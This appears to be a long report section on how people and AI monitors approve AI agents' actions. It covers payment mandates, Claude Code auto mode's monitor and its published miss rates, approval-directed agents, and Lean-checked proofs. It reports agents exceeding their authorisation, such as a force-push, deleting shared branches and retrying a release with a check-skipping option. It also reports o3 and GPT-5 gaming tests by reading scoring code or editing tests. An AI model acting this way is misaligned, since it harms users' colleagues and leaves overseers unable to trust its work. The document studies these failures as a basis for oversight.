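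AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a standard for purchases by AI agents, guards against both problems. A user can approve an exact basket of goods, or she can sign a set of constraints and let the agent complete the purchase while she is away. She signs on a screen that no language model controls, and deterministic software checks the purchase against her constraints. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute.

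That software can check only some of what she asks for. In a sample mandate from AP2, the user wants "some cool red shoes in my size", names no seller, requires that she can return them, and sets a deadline. Software can check the refund terms and the deadline, but the agent has to guess what she thinks is cool. (Formal specifications try to make the whole goal checkable.)

AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. There is some evidence that agents keep following instructions that are no longer right. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites 320 runs of two coding agents whose instruction file was out of date. Where nobody had corrected it, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file instead of the existing code.

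### People reject plans more often than actions

According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. This doesn't show that they judge plans better, because a plan contains many actions and so gives them more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, independently of one another, and rejects any plan that contains a step she objects to. She will reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without reading them any more closely than she reads single actions.

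A rejection rate also counts both the bad plans a user catches and the good ones she wrongly rejects. If a fifth of the plans are bad, a user who catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 25% of the good ones will reject 39% overall, the same rate as a user who rejects 39% of plans at random. Some rejections may also have nothing to do with quality. Claude can easily write another plan, so a user may turn one down because it has made her realise that she wants something else. Being able to do this is an advantage of approving at this level, but it is different from catching faults in the plan.

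He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested people's involvement in planning more directly. They had 248 people work with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. In a simulation, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers studied the effects of involving people in each stage. People could repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not help them judge when to trust the outcome, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. Taking part also required more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks.

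The agents in that experiment were much weaker than today's. A better agent would need fewer repairs, but its bad plans would probably be more plausible too.

Experienced developers appear to want to make fewer, larger decisions. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 of them. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. But their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review, and fewer check-ins would not prevent those.

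Someone who approves only the plan also needs a way to check whether the agent followed it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. It also found that how much freedom agents had varied much more between developers than between activities. Current limits on agents may therefore depend more on personal habit than on risk, and the paper recommends that teams agree on them.

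### What an approved goal leaves open

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a test of the mode's automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user had authorised. The check let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

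One user, for example, had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request. The action was a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a piece of code and can erase colleagues' work. Tidying a pull request sometimes involves a force-push, so the request is some evidence of consent, but the user didn't mention one. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the check's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

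About nine misses are too few to show how common this is, but other incidents at Anthropic followed the same pattern. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only those on her own machine, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and Claude picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. When a user wanted read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Each user had approved a reasonable goal but could fairly say she hadn't approved how Claude pursued it.

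A mandate therefore needs a rule for whatever it doesn't mention. Anthropic's check treats everything that Claude chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applying this rule to all of the hundreds of unmentioned choices in a long task would bring back constant prompts, but Anthropic exempts actions with little potential for harm. OpenAI gives agents more discretion, expecting them to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects.

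A mandate could combine the two by letting the agent do anything its user can easily undo and requiring it to ask about the rest. This would have stopped the force-push while letting the agent correct spelling mistakes in the same pull request. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive the emails instead, and to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing.

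Means can also go wrong without destroying anything. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on its ordinary work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds first and then averages across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer passed the test, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. Using another fly might have produced a badly wrong answer, and even the right answer did not show how much the flies differed.

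Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user requests and what the agent does. They say a user who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion as well as work, because the agent decides which procedure to follow. The scientists debated how much of the procedure to spell out in the prompt. A short prompt left the method to the agent, while a detailed one took more effort to write, and the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt than with the long one, but cost less to run.

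For superhuman work, the approver usually can't write a detailed prompt, since someone who could spell out the method would have less need of the AI. The agent could instead report the choices it makes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) adds three reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: one for important choices the plan left open, one for changes to the plan that need the user's approval, and one for conclusions the evidence doesn't support. On five research tasks adapted from known failures, Codex disclosed the key problems only with the reviews. But every task contained a problem to disclose, so the results don't show how often the reviews would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

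### Side effects that are as hard to judge as the means

Even with today's AI, an approver can lack the expertise to check the work she approves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent to build a working healthcare platform. She could not have written it alone, and she could not realistically oversee it by reading all of its code. A person in that position can test whether a screen does what she wanted, but ordinary use wouldn't show her whether strangers could download patient records.

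Even experts may be unable to tell whether a superhuman output meets a goal they approved. Suppose a company approves the goal of a pesticide that kills aphids without harming bees, and an AI designs a compound unlike any in use. When only the goal needs approval, nobody at the company has to understand why the compound works, but they still need to know whether it harms bees. That might depend on how it breaks down in soil or what it does to a hive over several winters. Working this out from the design could be as hard as judging the design. The company also can't forbid effects that nobody there has thought of, such as the loss of a fungus that keeps another pest in check.

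Limits on what an AI may touch are easier to enforce than limits on consequences. The company can check that the AI spent less than $1 million and that the compound stayed inside a sealed greenhouse, even if nobody understands the chemistry. However, the pesticide can't protect crops in the field until someone decides to release it, and that decision requires the judgement about side effects that was postponed when the mandate was approved. Field trials can inform some of that judgement, but they take several seasons.

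### Could an AI predict what people would approve?

It is disputed whether people who can judge neither the means nor the side effects can still be relied on to say what they value. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind and her colleagues, including Jain, argued in a December 2024 post that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human values. Charlie Steiner, a commenter who writes about AI alignment, objected that this is convenient for easy questions but breaks down for hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and may reject their own answer when asked what they think of it.

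Bridgers replied that people can be poor at expressing their values and still be the only source of information about them. If nobody would endorse an action, even under the best conditions for thinking about it, it is not in line with human values. She imagined people writing a constitution for an AI. They would discuss a series of questions, the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it applied to particular cases, and they would criticise the result. The AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier answers, and they would have to think again.

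Steiner doubted that better conditions would produce consistent answers, since people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the question. He preferred to have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. His strongest argument was that a committee is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict it. Before an important decision, the AI could predict the committee's response to its proposal and treat that as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Steiner added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

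Bridgers's best reply was to ask how anyone would know the prediction was accurate. Somebody has to compare what the AI has learned with what people say. She accepted that people could do less once the AI had passed such a test, but some checking would have to continue because values change and systems drift. An AI might also behave differently in use than it did in training.

Her reply requires committees to meet on only a sample of decisions. If 300 randomly chosen predictions all matched the verdicts of real committees, one could be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar proposals was below 1%. But Steiner's point about inconsistency makes such a test harder to interpret. If two real committees would disagree about 10% of proposals, predictions that differ from one committee's verdicts 10% of the time may be as good as a second committee's verdicts.

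Bridgers also says her argument is more about training, evaluation and monitoring than about decisions during use. It is therefore a good reason to keep people as a check on what an AI has learned about their values, but a much weaker reason to require their sign-off on each output. The argument from authority is different, because when people have a right to decide, predicting how they would vote does not replace letting them vote.

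### Approval-directed agents

Steiner's predicted committee resembles an older proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, imagines a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't normally rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can base a split-second choice on what Hugh would conclude after several hours of thought.

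A mandate fixes the goal and leaves the means open, whereas Christiano proposed that people approve an agent's actions. He feared that an agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its user and have a reason to hide it. He thought mistakes about approval would be milder. For example, if an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent merely does lazy work, and the overseer will probably notice.

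Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when Arthur knows better ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by having Arthur imagine a Hugh with more time, assistants and powerful computers, and by letting each agent help to oversee a more capable successor.

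Hugh's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge at −1,000 and a safe detour at 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

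Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, wants to keep the idea because it resists manipulation, although he rejects Christiano's methods for building such agents. An agent that maximises the approval it will eventually receive has a reason to deceive the person who gives that approval, whereas an agent that judges each plan by what she would think of it now will reject a plan to deceive her, because she would object to it. This supports Steiner's remark about manipulation, at least in principle.

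Byrnes describes two problems that the researcher Abram Demski raised. Nobody could rate the billions of plans such an agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute's ratings may differ from hers. Even an accurate substitute would be no better than she is at judging a plan that relies on unfamiliar physics. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether these problems can be solved.

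For ordinary tasks, an agent could still handle choices its mandate doesn't cover by predicting whether its user would approve. An agent told to clean up a pull request would estimate whether its user, on reflection, would approve of a force-push. But Anthropic's check often failed at a similar judgement, and an agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is wrongly confident. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult him even if it already knows what he wants. To measure how often the agent wrongly expects approval, a mandate could require it to ask about, say, a random one in twenty of the choices it expects its user to approve.

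## Proofs and automated checks in place of a human reader

Asking an approver about a sample of an AI's choices helps only if she can judge them. She may not have to judge some superhuman outputs herself, because the AI can supply evidence that is much easier to check than the output was to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Researchers disagree about how many important outputs can be checked this easily.

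### Whether checking is easier than producing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't inspect a powerful AI's output to find out whether its consequences will be good. The output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, and the AI is useful because it has information about the world that people lack. If people could foresee every effect of the AI's plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check first.

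Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that verifying a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He also doubts that safety depends on a single decisive act, since AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, which people could presumably check one at a time. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike likewise argues that alignment research is much easier to verify than to produce.

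John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this intuition comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that people often borrow it from NP, roughly the class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

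A commenter replied that an approver doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If she can't tell whether a program stops, she can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. Another example from the same discussion shows why this often works. Finding out whether 8,633 is the product of two primes takes some work, and for a number with hundreds of digits it can take an enormous amount. But whoever made 8,633 by multiplying 89 by 97 can supply those factors, and then the check is quick.

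Wentworth's more troubling argument is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure, because a producer who wants to deceive can hide a flaw anywhere. The commenter answered that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. That is a good reason to use critics, but as another reader objected, confirming one flaw doesn't establish that there are no others.

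Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He suspects that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them, and he expects people who delegate research to an AI to miss flaws in the same way. One reader had the opposite experience. When he looked closely at popular products, he usually found clever ideas he could never have invented.

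Christiano is most clearly right about proofs and factorisations, where people can say exactly what they want and the AI can attach the evidence. Wentworth's doubts apply better to buying a refrigerator or a research programme, because the buyer can't list everything that matters to her. Yudkowsky discusses plans whose effects depend on how the world responds, and evidence attached to such a plan can cover only what somebody has described of the world.

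### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier for Bun, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even Alpöge wrote that he still intended to do his best to understand the argument.

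The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Lean's *kernel*, a fairly small program, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the square of an even number n is even, one writes n as 2k, so n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), and the kernel checks each equality. It never accepts a step because it looks plausible, and it isn't subject to approval fatigue.

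This replaced reading the proof, but people still had to establish several things. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

The first question is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean has to assign the function a value there, although it ordinarily has none. A number theorist can read this statement in a minute. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose definitions specialists have vetted. *Formalizing zeta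 and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody had tailored it to what Claude could prove.

Next, the code has to compile, which means Lean processes all of it without an error. Dozens of people reported that it compiled, and they all obtained the same exported proof.

The third question is whether the code proves that statement or an easier one, since a huge library could define something easier under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. According to pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the 175,187 files contain everything the proof claims, and the rest only support them.

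Finally, the proof has to be valid. An *axiom* is a statement Lean accepts without proof, so anybody could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the axioms behind Alpöge's main theorems, which are only the three that Lean users normally rely on. Several independently written programs also checked the proof, in case Lean's own kernel had a fault.

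Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the times of his checks at MIT, all on the day of the release:

| Check | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Lean compiles all 175,187 files | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel rechecks every file | about 18:17 |
| The checker nanoda accepts the whole proof | 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| The checker con-leche accepts the whole proof | 21:19, after 3 minutes |
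| The checker lean4lean accepts every file | about 21:55 |

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The checks produced hardly any false alarms. With its normal settings, lean4lean ran out of steps on five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

An approver who signed off on this proof would be vouching for a short statement and a set of checks, and could do that honestly without following the argument. Whether that should satisfy mathematicians is a separate question. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a shorter version of the Lean code, about 76,000 lines long, and six checkers had accepted it by the next day.

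### When the statement is hard to check

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because people had agreed on its statement beforehand and could write it in a line. Buzzard shows how even a short statement can be formalised incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. His Lean version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

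People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had accidentally covered only odd values of a, b and c. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would always be even and cⁿ always odd, so they could never be equal. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this weaker statement, even if it were labelled Fermat's Last Theorem.

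Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. Buzzard estimates that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. But the proof is less reassuring about whether the statement is too weak than about whether it is false. Reading all 5,600 lines would take about 14 hours at the rate used above, and an organisation could spend that long on an important result.

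Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, and Buzzard counts 290 that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. Lean then confirms the theorem, but not the written argument. They find such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An approver who wants to know only whether a theorem is true can ignore the written version, but she must have it checked separately if she plans to publish it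 or build on its method.

### Whether a proof can fool the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated faults, one in each checker. The nanoda developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after someone reported the cause.

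Shortly afterwards, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Some contrary evidence emerged a few days later. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more faults in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught every fault the AI found. This only partly answers Paulson, because the faults were found through a deliberate search.

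A better answer is to prove that the checker itself works. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the software that turns its code into a running program. To guard against those, the developers translated the checker into Rust, another programming language. A false proof would have to get past both versions, and their supporting software is unlikely to share a fault.

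Claude took part in almost every stage of this work. It found the Riemann proof with Alpöge, it wrote con-leche and the proof about con-leche under heavy human supervision, and Sutherland and Rubinstein used it to run their checks. But the result depends much less on Claude's honesty than on the programs that did the checking. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, other people wrote nanoda, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the tests. If Claude had only given its opinion each time, its three opinions would have been close to a single piece of evidence.

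Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). An AI trying to pass off a false theorem would now probably have more success with a misleading statement than with an attack on the checker.

### Programs

People can check programs in the same way, provided they can write a *specification*, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy, against which a machine can check it. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. For the input 3, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3, 3. The company keeps adding requirements, but a bad program can satisfy all except the last version:

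| The output must… | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| be in ascending order | an empty list |
| also have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| also contain the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| also contain each value equally often | none |

A proof checker could rigorously confirm that a program meets the first version, and the program would still be useless. Even the last version sets no time limit and doesn't forbid the program from sending the list to a stranger.

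Most companies rely on tests instead, which check particular inputs. Tests take little work and need no mathematics, but they cover very few of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a test suite might try a few thousand. Wei thinks anyone can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but ordinary use would not reveal a privacy flaw there, just as it would not on the healthcare platform described earlier.

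Amazon Web Services uses both proofs and tests to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, according to Lean's website. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model has certain security properties. They also run the model and the real program on the same inputs and look for differences. The proofs cover every input to the model, and the tests check that the program customers use behaves like the model.

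One objection in the comments under Wentworth's second post is that writing down what one wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof. AI has weakened the first half of this objection by making proofs much less work to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. This year, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But a proof doesn't settle what a company's software should do. An AI can draft the specification too, but the approver then has to work out whether the draft leaves out something she cares about.

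Specialists can also miss such gaps. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* omits one extension of the hypothesis because Mathlib defines the function involved as 0 wherever a certain infinite sum has no value. A straightforward formal version would therefore contain zeros that don't exist in the real mathematics. Someone who knew both the mathematics and the library noticed the problem, but a company's specification for a new billing system is unlikely to get the same attention.

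### Passing tests without doing the task

Training an AI to pass tests rewards it for finding such gaps. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how often OpenAI's o3 model cheated at programming and research tasks. On one set it cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%), and on another in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%). METR suggested the difference might arise because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. When asked to make a program faster, for example, o3 found the answer the scoring code had already computed and returned it.

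Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured the same behaviour more directly later that year in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions, for instance by editing the tests. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Both models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

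Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 700 of them, and games the tests on 100 of the other 300. The tests reject the remaining 200, or 67% of the bad outputs, which is a far higher detection rate than most of the human reviewers described earlier achieved. Yet one in eight of the outputs that pass is bad, and that share could grow if the developer trains the next model to pass the same tests.

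Keeping some tests secret and running tests where the model can't edit them both help. A proof about all possible inputs helps more, because the model can't prepare for particular cases. None of these measures protects against a missing requirement. A program can pass secret tests of its speed and accuracy and still leak data if nobody thought to test for leaks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend this kind of checking to AI systems that act on the world. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI's behaviour will meet the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on probability, such as a chance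 of harm below one in a million per year.

An AI might operate the gates of a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water and now contains 80. According to the world model, a storm lasts at most 12 hours and brings in at most 6 units an hour, and the gates can release 5 an hour. The specification requires that the reservoir never overflow. The AI proposes to open the gates fully when a storm begins. The level would then rise by at most 1 unit an hour, reaching at most 92 after 12 hours, so the verifier can prove that the plan meets the specification under the world model.

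The approver doesn't have to understand how the AI found its plan, which might cover hundreds of gates and be too complicated for her to follow. But suppose a storm brings in 8 units an hour. The level would rise by 3 units an hour and reach 116 in 12 hours, well above what the reservoir can hold. The error would be in the world model, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification could also be wrong, because it doesn't mention the village downstream, which the open gates might flood while the reservoir stays below its limit.

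Yudkowsky's argument applies to both gaps. He compares a superhuman plan to an air conditioner design shown to people in the thirteenth century, who couldn't understand why the air came out cold because they didn't know the physics behind it. If a plan relies on physics missing from the world model, the verifier can't prove that the plan works, and people lose its benefit. If the AI adds the physics itself, somebody has to check the addition, and experiments may be the only way. Wentworth's doubt applies to the specification, since people often can't say what they value well enough for a machine to check it.

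Defenders can reply that engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using imperfect models, and that a written assumption is easier to criticise than an unexplained recommendation. A hydrologist who couldn't follow the AI's plan could still say that 6 units an hour is too low. This seems an advantage over asking her to approve the whole plan. The advantage is greatest in narrow fields with good existing models, such as power grids or dams, and smallest for something like a new pesticide or an economic policy.

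In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach. Since then, the verifier seems to have advanced much faster than the other two parts, at least judging by progress in mathematics. AI can now write enormous proofs and machines can check them within hours, but neither ability can establish how much rain a storm can bring.

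An operator can at least measure the inflow and hand control to a cautious backup rule when the inflow exceeds what the model allows. With 8 units an hour flowing in, the reservoir in the example would be full in less than seven hours even with every gate open, so the alarm would give people time to leave but would come too late to prevent the flood. To prevent it, the operator would have had to keep the water lower before the storm, which the approved plan gave her no reason to do.

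## AI monitors that grant or refuse approval

A proof checker needs a precise statement of what is acceptable, and most requests to an agent don't include one. When a user asks an agent to "tidy up my files", for example, somebody has to judge whether the user would want a particular file deleted. An *AI monitor* makes such judgements in place of a human approver, allowing or blocking each action by another model before it takes effect.

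Claude Code's auto mode is probably the best-documented example. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283, so a monitor is now the default approver.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the monitor. Anthropic lets Claude read files and search code without review, because neither changes anything. Claude may also edit files inside the user's project, since programmers can normally inspect an edit and restore an earlier version. Narrow permissions the user has already granted, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

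Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and delegating work to other agents. In March 2026 the monitor was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, Claude proceeds. If not, the monitor reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

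The monitor applies more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised the action. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing reviews or interfering with other people's work. For example, Claude once tried to release a program, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skipped it. Auto mode should block the second attempt. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, which includes sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

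The monitor receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of anything Claude has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that Claude can't argue for its own action, and leaves out the contents because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. The drawback is that if Claude proposes canceling a job called abc123, the monitor can't determine whether Claude looked up that name or made it up.

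After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the decisions. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

### False alarms and misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | First answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
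| Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, the monitor blocks 40 ordinary actions instead of about 850, but it also lets through more of the actions it should stop.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Among 100,000 actions, auto mode would block about 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 400 good ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistaken. This is tolerable because Claude usually only has to try again after a mistaken block, which is also why auto mode doesn't call the user after every block. In a session of 5,000 ordinary actions, however, false alarms alone would on average reach the limit of twenty blocks.

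By the approval inequality, a check with these error rates is better than both accepting everything and refusing everything when the expected harm is between about 0.005 and 5.9 times the expected value, ignoring the check's running cost. For the engineer who caught 60% of bad changes, the range was 0.08 to 2.4.

This calculation combines a false alarm rate and a detection rate from different sets of actions, each with its own limits. The 10,000 ordinary actions came from Anthropic's employees, so the false alarm rate applies to people who work as they do. The 52 overreaching actions are the most realistic test of misses, but there are so few that the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed, which is the kind an approver of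 superhuman outputs has most reason to worry about. The synthetic leaks are numerous, but they cover only one type of harm.

By August, Anthropic had results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that fall may reflect practice on known attacks, although the improvement also held on the unseen attacks. These rates are not directly comparable with the 17% figure, which came from real overreach rather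 than deliberately malicious attacks.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. As given earlier, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database. These rates are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes did equal harm. For example, if each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 420 sessions in auto mode and 160 under manual approval, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%.

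### Harm that the command doesn't show

Outside tests have been less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests. A second-hand summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, reports a miss rate of 81.0% over 253 actions that changed something, largely because file edits skip the monitor. Requests this ambiguous are presumably rarer in practice, but the result shows that a monitor's effectiveness depends heavily on which actions it reviews.

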